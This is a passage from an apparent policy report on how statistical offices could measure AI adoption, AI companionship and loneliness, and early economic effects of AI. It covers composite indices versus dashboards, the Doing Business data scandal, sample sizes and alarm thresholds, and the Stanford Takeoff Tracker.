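The Census Bureau's June 2025 household survey, published ten months later, also asked people what they thought of AI. The bureau describes the survey as experimental in *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026). The public data file covers 7,485 people, according to Ford and Ford's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists* (2026), so roughly a quarter of the sampled households responded.

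People in households that used AI could tick statements about it. According to USAFacts, 14 per cent ticked a statement that they trusted the information it gave them, and 11 per cent that they controlled how it used their data. About 22 per cent felt in control of when they were using AI, 24 per cent were worried about their careers, and 42 per cent felt more productive. An unticked box is weak evidence of distrust, because someone who trusts AI on recipes but not on medicine might leave it blank. A scale from 0 to 10, like the one for life satisfaction, would show how many people are in the middle.

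Among people in households that did not use AI, 32 per cent of those who gave a clear answer had actively opted out, and women were more likely than men to have done so. A rise in the share opting out could be an early sign of lost trust. Adoption rates would not show this, because they group people who refuse AI with people who have never needed it.

The survey's list of uses covered finding facts, schoolwork, work projects, creative tasks, brainstorming, AI built into other products, and jobs that people would otherwise have paid somebody to do. It left out companionship and personal advice. The survey also excluded children and had too few respondents aged 18 to 24 to report separately. It therefore could not measure young people's use of AI for companionship and personal advice, which is the use that worries parents most.

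There is no trend yet either. In March 2026 the Bureau asked instead about using AI for 11 tasks at work, as Stepler explains. The same round had questions on mental health and social connectedness, so the Bureau could compare the loneliness of workers who use AI with that of workers who don't. It could not make that comparison for people who use AI for company.

Eurostat found that about a third of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU had used generative AI in 2025, a quarter for private purposes, 15 per cent for work and 9 per cent for formal education. The private category could include both planning a holiday and talking to a virtual girlfriend every night. In Britain, the ONS's Opinions and Lifestyle Survey has included questions on AI, loneliness and the four wellbeing measures. By adding one question about AI companions, the ONS could study how their use relates to loneliness and wellbeing.

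An academic study of six European countries found that people who used social chatbots were more distressed than others in all six and lonelier in France, Germany, Italy and Poland, according to PsyPost's *Scientists observe striking link between social AI chatbots and psychological distress*.

### Young people and AI companions

The largest survey of young people's AI companionship came out in November 2026. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries (Век, *Исследование*, 2026). Of these, 82 per cent had used AI to look things up, 68 per cent had asked it for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). About 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship highly, compared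 with 12 per cent in Poland.

Young people who used AI as a companion were lonelier, as were those who often talked online to strangers or online-only friends. The strongest predictor of having no close friends of any kind was the lack of a trusted adult outside the family, which suggests that a government worried about isolated teenagers should look beyond their phone use. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) likewise reports that safety at home and family finances mattered more for wellbeing than online habits.

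Gallup did the survey online, so in countries where many young people have no internet access, its results describe those who are better off. The 33 per cent also depends on what counts as a companion. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, found that 72 per cent of US teenagers had used one at least once, and 52 per cent a few times a month, according to The Express Tribune. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) gives a figure of 27 per cent for American adult internet users who have significant emotional or social dealings with AI. An official question would need to name the behaviour, such as talking to AI because you wanted company, and a period, such as the past week.

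### Does loneliness lead to AI companions, or the reverse?

Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI changes people's social lives, or whether something else explains both. A one-off survey can be misleading.

If lonely people are more likely to use AI companions, comparing users with non-users can make companions look harmful even when they reduce loneliness. For example, among 1,000 people, 200 of them lonely, 80 of the lonely people and 80 of the others might use a companion. If companions had no effect, 50 per cent of users would be lonely, compared with 14 per cent of non-users. If companions instead ended loneliness for 20 of the 80 lonely users and harmed no one, the lonely share of users would fall to 38 per cent, still far above the share among non-users.

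**A repeated panel** asks the same people again. With two rounds, an analyst can estimate

L₂ = a + b × L₁ + c × U₁

where L₁ and L₂ are a person's loneliness in the first and second rounds, and U₁ is 1 if the person used a companion in the first round and 0 if not. The term b × L₁ allows for the fact that lonely people tend to stay lonely. The number c then estimates how much lonelier users became than non-users who started out equally lonely. Swapping the roles, and predicting later use from earlier loneliness, tests the other direction. Both effects may exist, and then each would feed the other.

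A panel can still mislead if something else changes between the rounds. Someone whose marriage ends, for example, may become lonelier and also start talking to a chatbot. For this reason, a study in *Psychological Science* that followed more than 2,000 people in English-speaking countries for 12 months also recorded major life events. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) described its finding on whether chatbots relieve loneliness as "a pretty clear no". Errors in the first measurement are a subtler problem. Two people who both answer "sometimes lonely" may differ a good deal, and the lonelier one is more likely to use a chatbot, so c will include some loneliness that was there from the start.

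The Census Bureau could run such a panel cheaply. It pays the members who answer its household survey $5 and may contact them again, according to its *High-Frequency Surveys Program, Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey*. The October 2025 questionnaire asked how often they felt lonely and how often they saw people they were close to, but it mentioned AI only as one example in a list of things that might help people cope with suicidal thoughts. Asking the same members about AI companionship every few months would turn the survey into a panel on AI and loneliness. Pew Research Center (2026) also has a standing panel, from which it surveyed 5,119 adults about AI in February.

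**A staggered rollout** gives people access to a technology at different times for reasons unrelated to how they feel. Ford and Ford cite the best-known AI example, a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,172 customer support agents who received an AI assistant in stages. Agents still waiting for the assistant served as the comparison group, and productivity rose by 15 per cent. The agents did not have to be persuaded to take part. A school system that introduced an AI tutor district by district could measure effects on learning and loneliness in the same way.

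Removing access can serve the same purpose. In November 2025 the companion service Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. If loneliness among 17-year-olds had then changed relative to that among 18-year-olds, losing the companions would have been a likely reason. To detect this, a statistical office would have needed a survey question about companion use and a large sample of teenagers before the restriction began, and the Census Bureau had neither.

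**A linked experiment** assigns access at random and follows people through an existing survey. Because chance decides who gets the companion, random assignment removes the problem of direction, but only for what the researchers assign. In a 2025 trial by MIT and OpenAI, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, and heavier users ended up lonelier. The researchers randomised the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, but participants chose how long they spent, so the finding about heavy use has the same problem of direction as a survey. Other experiments have found that a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. These results are short-term and don't show what happens after two years.

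A statistical office can't require people to use an AI companion, but it can work with researchers who offer a free subscription to a random half of consenting adults in a panel. Suppose the offer raises use from 10 to 30 per cent, and average loneliness on a ten-point scale falls by 0.05 points more in the group that received it. If the offer affects loneliness only through use of the companion, the difference comes from the extra 20 per cent who used it because of the offer, and the average effect on them is 0.05 / 0.20, or a quarter of a point. Because the effect on the whole group is small, the office would need many thousands of participants to detect it. The panel would continue after the subscription ended, so it could also show whether people who took up the offer were seeing more or less of their friends a year later.

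## Choosing between a single index and a set of indicators

A statistical office that measured everything discussed so far would have dozens of figures, from firms' AI adoption rates to graduates' pay and teenagers' loneliness. It could publish them side by side as a dashboard, or rescale, weight and combine them into a single number, called a composite index.

An index can reasonably combine unlike things. GDP adds haircuts to steel using market prices as weights, and a large body of theory explains what those prices mean and when they are misleading. *Mashup Indices of Development* (Ravallion 2011) calls an index a "mashup" if its producer has no such guidance and can choose the components and weights almost freely. Any index of AI's spread or effects would be a mashup for now, because nobody has a theory of how many points of adoption are worth one point of youth employment.

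### How to build an index

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's research centre, divides the construction of an index into ten steps. The result depends largely on four of them, which are choosing, rescaling, weighting and combining the indicators. The others include filling gaps in the data and testing how much the result depends on the choices made.

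The handbook advises deciding what the index should measure before looking at the available data. It warns against mixing inputs, such as research spending, with outputs, such as new products, in a performance index. Including two indicators of nearly the same thing counts it twice. For example, in an index of firms' readiness for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88.

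Because indicators come in different units, the builder has to put them on a common scale. A common method is

score = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

which gives the weakest country 0 and the strongest 1. Suppose the share of firms using AI runs from 5 to 45 per cent across a group of countries. Country A, with 41 per cent, scores 0.9, and country B, with 25 per cent, scores 0.5. The second indicator is the share of workers who had any training during the year, which runs from 0 to 80 per cent. A has 24 per cent and scores 0.3, while B has 48 per cent and scores 0.6.

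| How the builder combines the scores | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | **0.60** | 0.55 |
| Average with 40 per cent of the weight on AI use and 60 on training | 0.54 | **0.56** |
| Geometric mean (multiply the two scores and take the square root) | 0.52 | **0.55** |
| Equal weights, after a new country joins with 65 per cent of firms using AI | 0.45 | **0.47** |

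A leads only if AI use gets more than about 43 per cent of the weight, so a reader who trusts the ranking needs a reason to prefer a weight of 50 per cent to one of 40. The geometric mean favours B because it penalises uneven scores. In the last row, nothing has changed in A or B, but the new country has extended the scale for AI use, which cuts A's score on it from 0.9 to 0.6 and B's from 0.5 to 0.33. Fixing the top and bottom of each scale in advance prevents this, but requires two more arbitrary numbers per indicator.

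Equal weights also set an implicit exchange rate between AI use and training. On the original scales, one extra point of AI use adds as much to the index as two extra points of training. After the newcomer joins, it adds only as much as 1.3 points of training. The people building the index probably would not have chosen either rate deliberately.

### The Human Development Index

The best-known case of a hidden exchange rate is in the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990. It combines life expectancy, schooling and the logarithm of income per head, each rescaled from 0 to 1. Until 2010 the index was a plain average of the three, and critics objected that a gain in health counted the same however bad a country's health was. Rodríguez's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* gives the example of an HIV epidemic, after which a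 country should have more reason than before to improve health. As head of research for the Human Development Report, he defended its switch to a geometric mean, under which the same improvement raises a country's score most when it is made in the weakest component.

The switch had a side effect. The HDI implicitly puts a price on life, because one can work out how much extra income would make up for losing a year of life expectancy. Under the new formula the price is

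V = y × ln(y / y₀) / (E − 20)

where y is income per head, y₀ is the income that scores zero, and E is life expectancy, with 20 years scoring zero. Zimbabwe had an income of $176 a head and a life expectancy of 47 years, and the 2010 report set y₀ at $163, the lowest income in its data. This makes V about 50 cents. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated $0.51 for Zimbabwe, $5.51 for Liberia and about $9,000 for the richest countries. A policy that cost Zimbabweans a year of life each and raised their yearly income by 52 cents would have counted as human development.

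Rodríguez answered that the index measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, rather than welfare to be maximised. Extra income adds almost nothing to capabilities in a rich country, so it takes an enormous sum to match one more year of life there. Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, added that most people would rather spend an extra year in Italy's conditions than in Zimbabwe's, so the year should add more to Italy's score. He argues that concern for the poor should enter later, in judging how the world as a whole is doing, and faults the UN report for omitting that stage.

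Both replies are reasonable defences of the geometric mean, but they don't justify the 50-cent figure, which comes mostly from the choice of y₀. That zero point happened to lie just below Zimbabwe's income. With a zero point of $100, which later reports adopted, the same formula gives about $3.70. Fleurbaey accepts that results near the zero point depend heavily on where it is set, and recommends either arguing strongly for its position or testing others. The schooling part has the opposite fault. According to Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, the new formula values extra schooling at many times its economic return.

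The HDI has still had some success. Ravallion credits it with making many people aware of parts of welfare that money does not buy, which is roughly what its founders wanted. There is less evidence that it changed policy. The economist T. N. Srinivasan argued in 1994 that Sri Lanka's long lives and high literacy were widely known before the index existed, and that other countries had not copied Sri Lanka. In response to criticism, the producers adopted a geometric mean and added one version that leaves out income and another that adjusts for inequality. But they never reconsidered giving health, education and income a third of the weight each.

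### How certain a ranking is

Rankings also suggest more precision than the data support. Bjørn Høyland, Kalle Moene and Fredrik Willumsen estimated the uncertainty in the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business Index, which ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a firm. Georgia ranked 18th, but its true position could have been anywhere from 11th to 59th. For Mauritius, ranked 27th, the range was 16th to 77th. The data could separate the best countries from the worst but gave little information about the order of those in between, so the economists recommended publishing broad groups instead.

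Changing an index's weights can alter decisions based on it even when the old and new versions have a correlation above 0.95, a figure producers often cite to show that the weights hardly matter. Ravallion tested this on another World Bank index, which rates the policies of poor countries. The Bank uses the ratings to share out cheap loans, with extra weight on governance. The weighted and unweighted ratings had a correlation of 0.96, but the loan formula magnifies small differences. The extra weight therefore raised the loans of 16 of the 77 countries by at least 20 per cent and cut those of 15 others by at least that much. Similarly, a tiny difference in an index can decide whether an alarm with a fixed threshold goes off. A better test than correlation is whether other reasonable weights would have led to the same decision.

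### The end of Doing Business

The Doing Business ranking was very influential. The World Bank cited it in support of $15.5 billion of lending, and it featured in national election campaigns. A cabinet minister in a developing country told Ravallion that his president had ordered him to raise the country's low ranking quickly. A few simple legal changes improved the ranking markedly, but the minister admitted that they would probably do little for the country's development.

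Then the Bank's own staff began to alter the data. According to *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a law firm's report to the Bank's board, in October 2017 the finished 2018 edition placed China 85th, down from 78th. Chinese officials had complained for months, and the Bank was negotiating a capital increase with its member governments. Under pressure from senior management, a few project leaders looked for figures they could plausibly change without affecting other countries' results. They changed three, on starting a business, creditors' legal rights and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly one point out of 100, which was enough to lift it seven places, back to 78th.

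Any official figure can come under pressure, but tampering with this index was unusually rewarding. Many of its components rested on expert judgement, and countries in the middle had such similar scores that small changes moved them many places in the ranking. On a dashboard, the same changes would have altered three separate indicators that few people read.

Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021), in *Doing Business*, an outside review for the World Bank, recommended removing the overall index and the rankings, as an earlier panel had in 2013. They objected that the weights were arbitrary and that some measures have no clear best value. Less delay in registering a firm is clearly better, but nobody knows the best rate of corporate tax, so ranking countries by low taxes builds in a political opinion. They wanted to keep collecting the data, which they thought uniquely useful, but the Bank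 discontinued the whole report on 16 September 2021, in a statement that began with the need for trust in its research (World Bank (2021)). Researchers lost a long series of comparable figures because of the index built on them. An office that publishes an AI index should keep it separate from the underlying statistics, so that it can drop the index and still publish the statistics.

### What AI indices measure

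Several organisations already rank countries on AI or on digital technology more broadly. The table shows the make-up of four of these indices, using the 2024 editions of the Stanford and Tortoise rankings.

| Index | Producer | Ingredients | What a high score mostly reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Preparedness Index | International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation in 174 economies | Wealth and effective government |
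| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Stanford University | 42 indicators for 36 countries, including research papers, private investment and AI laws | The size of a country's AI research and industry |
| Global AI Index | Tortoise Media, a British news company | 122 indicators for 83 countries on investment, innovation and implementation | The capacity to build AI, and government support for it |
| Digital Economy and Society Index, until 2022 | European Commission | More than 30 indicators for EU members on skills, networks, business and public services | General digital development |

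The AI indices from the IMF, Stanford and Tortoise don't mainly measure AI's spread. The IMF's index has no figure for AI use, which is defensible in a measure of preparedness, but use could triple in a country without changing its score. The United States ranks first in both the Stanford and Tortoise indices but 23rd in Microsoft's estimates of AI use in mid-2025. Stanford's tool ranked India fourth in the world on data for 2023, although Indians use Claude only about a quarter as much as their share of the world's working-age population would suggest. These results are compatible because a big country can build a lot of AI that most of its people never use. A minister would therefore learn little from the rankings about how soon AI would affect the country's clerks.

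Separating the spread of AI from wealth is harder, even with a direct measure of use. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between their estimates of AI use and GDP per head, and access to electricity, internet access and digital skills also rise strongly with income. A ranking by AI use is therefore mostly a ranking by income, and it is more informative to look at how far a country lies from the level its income would predict. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore are far above that level, and the United States and Denmark are below it. The IMF's index is linked to income partly by design, because its components include internet access and schooling. Its average score is about 0.68 for advanced economies and 0.32 for low-income ones.

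Some of these indices include government policy. Stanford's tool counts the AI laws a country has passed, so a ban raises the count just as a subsidy does. Strategies and laws are also inputs, and under the OECD handbook's approach they would be kept separate from outcomes such as use. A country could rise in the rankings by publishing a strategy, before any firm changed its behavior.

From 2014 to 2022 the European Commission ranked member states by the Digital Economy and Society Index, a weighted average of scores in four areas. Since 2023 it has instead published the individual indicators in its yearly report on the EU's "Digital Decade" and compared them with targets for 2030. A country can now see how far it is from a target. Under the ranking, it could improve on every measure and still fall because others had improved faster. One target, however, is for 75 per cent of firms to use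 cloud computing, data analytics or AI, so a firm that runs its accounts on cloud software counts towards it even if it uses no AI.

### What averaging does to a warning

An index used to compare countries has different requirements from one used to warn of sudden changes. Suppose an office follows ten unrelated indicators and measures each one's monthly change in standard deviations. One month, the hiring of junior staff falls by four standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance, and the other nine indicators don't move. The average of the ten falls by 0.4. But the average normally varies by about 0.32, so a change of at least 0.4, up or down, happens by chance about one month in five, and anyone watching only the index would see nothing unusual. Similarly, if an adoption score jumped from 0.2 to 0.6 in an index with 30 equally weighted parts, the index would rise by only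 about 0.013.

Opposite changes can also cancel out in a single index. If data centre construction soared while junior hiring collapsed, an index that rose with both could stay flat despite a large change in the economy. Reversing the sign on hiring would fix this for an index of how strongly AI is affecting the country, but that index would not measure how well the country was doing. A statistical office would have to choose which of the two to publish, and journalists would probably still confuse them in headlines.

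An index is better at detecting change when many indicators move a little in the same direction. If all ten indicators fell by one unit in the same month, none would look remarkable alone, but the average would fall by a full unit, more than three times its usual variation. Recessions reach most industries at about the same time, so economists combine surveys of business confidence into one indicator of the business cycle, which reduces the risk of false signals, according to the OECD handbook. By contrast, the evidence on AI so far shows a marked gap in employment among young workers in exposed occupations and little change in total employment. A statistical office should therefore expect the first serious effects to appear in a few indicators, where an average is least likely to detect them.

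A statistical agency can use both an index and separate indicators. Averaging makes sense for several noisy measures of the same thing. For example, the average of three surveys of workers' AI use, put on a common scale, would be steadier than any one of them, provided they didn't share the same fault. Averaging makes little sense for adoption, junior hiring and electricity use, which are different things that call for different responses, so they are better reported separately.

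### What a dashboard loses

The strongest argument for a single index is that people notice it. Alkire explains in *Measures of Human Development* that institutions have created international indices to attract policymakers' attention, expose poor performance and encourage change. The Doing Business website credited the project with inspiring or influencing 26 reforms, and argued that a single ranking creates pressure because politicians and journalists understand it easily. A table of 30 indicators rarely gets front-page coverage. The Stiglitz, Sen and Fitoussi commission favoured several measures over one, but it also worried about a "large and eclectic dashboard". A government can quote whichever indicator suits it, and adding indicators increases the number of false alarms.

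The World Bank's replacement for Doing Business shows why the choice is difficult. Business Ready began in 2024 with 50 economies and covered 101 in its 2025 edition (World Bank, *Business Ready 2025*). It scores ten topics on regulation, public services and efficiency. It also surveys firms about what happens in practice, whereas Doing Business mostly asked experts about the law (World Bank, *General Methodology*). Norman Loayza, the director responsible, told Reuters that "we actually don't even use the word rank in the report" (ThePrint). Critics quoted by Asia Times find the result fragmented and harder to interpret.

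Newspapers rank countries even when a dashboard doesn't. The New Times' *Rwanda takes top spot in Africa's 2025 business rankings* gives Rwanda an overall score of 67.94, which is the plain average of its scores for regulation (72.54), public services (59.81) and efficiency (71.47). If the producer of a dashboard doesn't choose the weights, someone else will, and the easiest choice is to weight everything equally.

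An office can limit this by making the dashboard easier to read than a league table. It could show perhaps eight indicators in the same order every month, each with its normal range, and name any outside that range in one sentence at the top. "Hiring of under-25s in office jobs is below its normal range; the other seven indicators are within theirs" is short enough for a headline and specific enough for a labour minister to know where to look. For readers who still want a single number, the office could copy the OECD's Better Life Index, a website where people set the weights themselves and see how the order of countries changes.

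## Setting frequency, sample size and warning thresholds

A statistical office needs to know how much hiring normally varies before it can report that hiring is outside its normal range, and it needs to report early enough for somebody to act. The table gives the earliest date at which each source could show the effect if AI began to cut hiring at American firms on 1 January 2027.

| Source | Frequency | Usual delay | Could first show the change |
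|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Every two weeks | Days | January 2027 |
| Current Population Survey | Monthly | Weeks | February 2027 |
| Stanford's dashboard of ADP payroll records | Monthly | About two months | March 2027 |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators, from wage records | Quarterly | About three quarters | End of 2027 |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Yearly | Until the following spring | Spring 2028 |
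| Annual Business Survey | Yearly | Up to two years | 2029 |

The delays in the last three rows are Goldschlag's estimates. By the time the wage records showed the change, a whole year's graduates would have looked for work.

The Census Bureau can publish the business survey quickly because it ignores replies that arrive after a round closes, at midnight on a Sunday, and does not edit the others. It had planned to publish the round that ended on 5 October 2025 four days later. The payroll dashboard is slower but much more detailed. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), it follows 25,000 firms and more than 730 occupations.

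### How many answers an office needs

The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes an annual sample of about 1.2 million firms, divided into six panels of about 200,000. The Bureau sends the questionnaire to one panel every two weeks, so each firm receives it every 12 weeks. After a year, the Bureau does not survey those firms again for at least another year. Replying is voluntary, and a response rate of 10 to 15 per cent gives 20,000 to 30,000 replies a round.

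If those answers came from a simple random sample, the margin of error would be

m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of firms using AI and n is the number of answers. With a share of 18 per cent and 20,000 answers, the margin is about 0.5 points either way. With 400 answers, roughly what a state with 2 per cent of the country's firms would supply, it is about 3.8 points. The true sampling error is usually somewhat larger, because some answers carry more weight than others. The Bureau estimates it by leaving out a tenth of the sample at a time and seeing how much the result moves.

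An early warning system also needs to know how large a change it can detect between two readings. A common rule of thumb is

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where d is the change and n is the number of answers in each reading. The 16 comes from accepting a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 20 per cent chance of missing a real change. Starting from 18 per cent, an office needs about 23,600 answers to detect a change of one point, 5,900 for two points and 950 for five. A state with 400 answers could reliably detect only a change of nearly eight points, about as much as the national rate rose in the year to November 2026.

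That yearly rise works out at about 0.3 points a round, so the national rate takes about seven weeks to move by one point. For a change this gradual, publishing every two weeks gives hardly more warning than publishing every month, so the short interval is useful only for detecting sudden jumps. Averaging six rounds covers all the panels and cuts the margin of error to about 0.2 points, but the average describes the rate about five weeks before the latest round.

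Neither the 0.5 nor the 3.8 includes nonresponse bias. This bias can shift over time, which matters more for early warning than a steady bias, because a steady bias would distort the level of AI use more than the change. Suppose AI users and non-users both reply at a rate of 12 per cent, and then the rate among users rises to 13 per cent, perhaps because AI is in the news. Measured adoption would rise from 18.0 to 19.2 per cent, an increase of more than twice the margin of error, even if no firm had changed its use of AI.

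The Bureau corrects for missing replies by giving more weight to similar firms that did reply, first within each state and then within each industry. In both steps it sorts firms into only three sizes, the largest being 20 or more employees, so a firm with 25 staff can stand in for one with 25,000. This hardly affects the share of firms using AI, since there are few very large firms, but it could distort any figure weighted by jobs.

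An office could measure the bias directly by phoning 1,000 randomly chosen non-respondents every quarter and asking only the question on AI. If most of them answered, the office would know their adoption rate to within about 2.4 percentage points. This would be a better use of money than enlarging the sample.

### What the pandemic surveys showed

The Census Bureau began its Small Business Pulse Survey in late April 2020, about six weeks after the US government declared a national emergency, and published the first results in mid-May. The Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A* (2025) reports that officials, journalists and academics praised the survey's speed. But some users said that a longer series would have helped them put the pandemic's effects in context. A survey that starts after a shock has no record of normal times, which is partly why the Bureau now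 runs the Pulse Survey's successor continuously.

The Household Pulse Survey, which the Bureau launched the same week, shows that a large sample can still give inaccurate results. It collected about 75,000 responses a round, but in most rounds fewer than one in ten of the households it contacted replied. Valerie Bradley, Shiro Kuriwaki and colleagues later compared its Covid vaccination figures with the official count of doses and found that in May 2021 it overstated the share of adults who had had a first dose by 14 points. A simple random sample of that size would have had a margin of error under 0.4 points. An even larger survey of Facebook users was 17 points too high, while a carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people came much closer.

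The error also grew during the spring, so the two big surveys overestimated the speed of the vaccination campaign as well as its reach. A quick online survey about AI could easily have the same problem.

### When figures fail or change

Even long-established surveys can become unreliable. The response rate for Britain's Labour Force Survey, the source of the unemployment rate, fell from nearly half of households in 2013 to about 17 per cent in mid-2023. That October the ONS suspended the results until February 2024 because it judged them too poor to publish. In the meantime it relied on tax records and benefit claims. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank, estimated in November 2024 that the survey had missed about 930,000 workers, nearly 3 per cent of everyone in work. An error of that size could hide a large effect of AI or be mistaken for one.

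Response fell over a decade, so a warning rule for the survey itself would have helped. An office could commit to an inquiry when response drops below a set level, and fund a replacement survey if it drops below a second, lower level. The ONS built a new survey and planned to switch to it in March 2024, but had still not done so at the end of 2025.

The US government shutdown of October and November 2025 stopped data collection with almost no notice. The Census Bureau lost three rounds of the business survey, covering 6 October to 16 November, and decided not to ask firms about those weeks afterwards. The BLS did not carry out October's household survey, so the United States has no unemployment rate for that month, the first gap since the series began in 1948. The BLS recovered October's payroll figures because employers could later look up whom they had paid, whereas households could not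 reliably remember whether they had looked for work in a particular week. Records are therefore a good backup for surveys, and an alarm rule needs to cover missing readings.

Figures can also change after publication. In February 2026 the BLS cut its estimate of the jobs that the US economy had added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, according to Fortune (2026). Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, took the new figures as a sign that AI was starting to raise productivity, which he estimated had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double its average over the past decade. The revision can account for only about a quarter of a percentage point of that growth, because it removed about 400,000 jobs from a total of nearly 160 million. But a rule that used first estimates would have relied on a job-growth figure about three times the revised one, so an office should test its rules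 on the figures available at the time, not the corrected ones.

### From a figure to an alarm

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, suggests changes that would show AI's effects were spreading beyond the building of data centres, including a sustained change in the job market for groups exposed to AI and a widening gap in productivity growth between more and less exposed industries. The note doesn't give a minimum duration for the first or a minimum size for the second, and a warning threshold needs both numbers.

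The Sahm rule for recessions is a good model for a warning threshold. Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed it in 2019 as a trigger for sending people money automatically at the start of a downturn. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. For example, if the lowest average was 3.6 per cent and the last three monthly rates were 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 per cent, the current average is 4.1 per cent and the rule signals a recession.

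The Sahm rule uses one figure, the unemployment rate, which is published monthly and revised little. Averaging reduces sampling error, and comparing unemployment with its recent low avoids having to decide what level is normal. On past data, the rule picked up every US recession since 1970 within a few months of its start. It gave a false alarm in July 2024, when unemployment reached 4.3 per cent but no recession followed. Sahm put much of the rise down to people, many of them immigrants, joining the workforce faster than firms were hiring.

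No warning rule for AI can have a track record, because the event it is meant to detect has not happened yet. An office can still run a rule on thirty years of employment data to count its false alarms. To estimate how often the rule would miss a real change, the office can add artificial falls in, say, the number of young paralegals to the real data and see whether and how soon the rule detects them.

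Watching many indicators multiplies the false alarms. If each of 20 independent indicators has a 5 per cent chance of going off in a month when nothing has changed, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64 per cent of months. Even a dashboard of eight would give a false alarm in 34 per cent of months. Real indicators are not independent, since a recession would set off most of the ones about jobs together. This makes false alarms fewer but more convincing.

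Many of the alarms will be false even when each indicator works well. Suppose the change an indicator is meant to detect has a 2 per cent chance of happening in any month. The indicator detects it 80 per cent of the time, but also gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of months without a change. Out of 1,000 months, 20 would have a real change, and the alarm would go off in 16 of them. It would also go off in 49 of the other 980, so only 16 of the 65 alarms, or about 25 per cent, would be real.

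Requiring a second, independent source to agree makes an alarm much more likely to be real. The chance that both sources give a false alarm is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, and the chance that both catch a real change is 64 per cent. The table shows how likely an alarm is to be real under three starting assumptions.

| Chance of a real change beforehand | After one alarm | After two independent sources agree |
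|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 34% |
| 2% | 25% | 84% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% |

However, requiring both sources to show a change means missing 36 per cent of real changes in a given month, against 20 per cent with one source. The second source also has to be separate, because a second reading from the same survey would repeat any error caused by new wording or a shift in who replies, and two successive three-month averages share two months of data.

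People who disagree about AI will read the same alarm differently, as the rows show, and informed economists can disagree widely about large effects. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5 per cent is a more reasonable baseline. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, presents three scenarios. In the "extreme" one, which is presented as a possibility and not a forecast, US growth reaches 15 per cent by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In the "modest" one, AI raises unemployment by only a tenth of a percentage point, which the monthly household survey could not distinguish from chance.

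A government can choose a threshold before the argument is settled by comparing the harm each mistake would do. If an alarm has a 25 per cent chance of being real, acting on it makes sense when missing a real change would do more than three times as much harm as responding to a false alarm. Adding a few survey questions easily passes that test, but a new benefit for displaced workers might not, and could wait for a second source.

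### Nordhaus's tests and the Takeoff Tracker

The Nobel prize-winning economist Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of the largest change of all, a lasting acceleration of growth. If computers and software can replace workers easily enough, the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital rises towards 100 per cent. Because machines can also make more machines, growth then speeds up without limit. Nordhaus derived six signs of this:

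- firms can easily substitute capital for labour
- productivity growth is rising
- capital's share of income is rising
- the stock of capital is growing faster than output, at an increasing rate
- computers, software and similar assets make up a rising share of capital
- official accounts are missing a growing amount of productivity growth.

Nordhaus first ran the tests on US data that ended around 2015. Four were negative or ambiguous. Only capital's share of income and the share of information capital were weakly positive. He extended those two trends and estimated that the acceleration, which he defined as growth above 20 per cent a year, was about a century or more away. In his simulation, the capital share climbs for decades before growth visibly speeds up, which would make it a leading indicator. But it can also rise because of housing costs or the way accountants classify income.

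The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a monthly dashboard based on this approach, the Takeoff Tracker, on 10 June 2026, and renamed it the Transformation Tracker within weeks. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) explains that the dashboard keeps Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital. It drops substitution and missing growth because they are hard to measure regularly, and the ratio of capital to output because that ratio might rise at first, then fall once each machine produced more. The lab added output growth, real interest rates, energy use and the share of spending on a product that ends up with owners of capital along its whole supply chain. It included interest rates because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must pay them more.

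For each of the 12 indicators, the lab uses data up to 2019 to simulate the range of values that would be normal without a change. It then compares the latest one-year average with that range. An average in the top 5 per cent of the range counts as strong evidence of transformation, one between the 80th and 95th percentiles as mild evidence, and one in the bottom 20 per cent as contradictory evidence. Anything else is neutral.

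| Evidence of transformation | Launch, June 2026 | Update of 1 July 2026 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Mild | 3 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Neutral | 7 | 6 | 7.2 |
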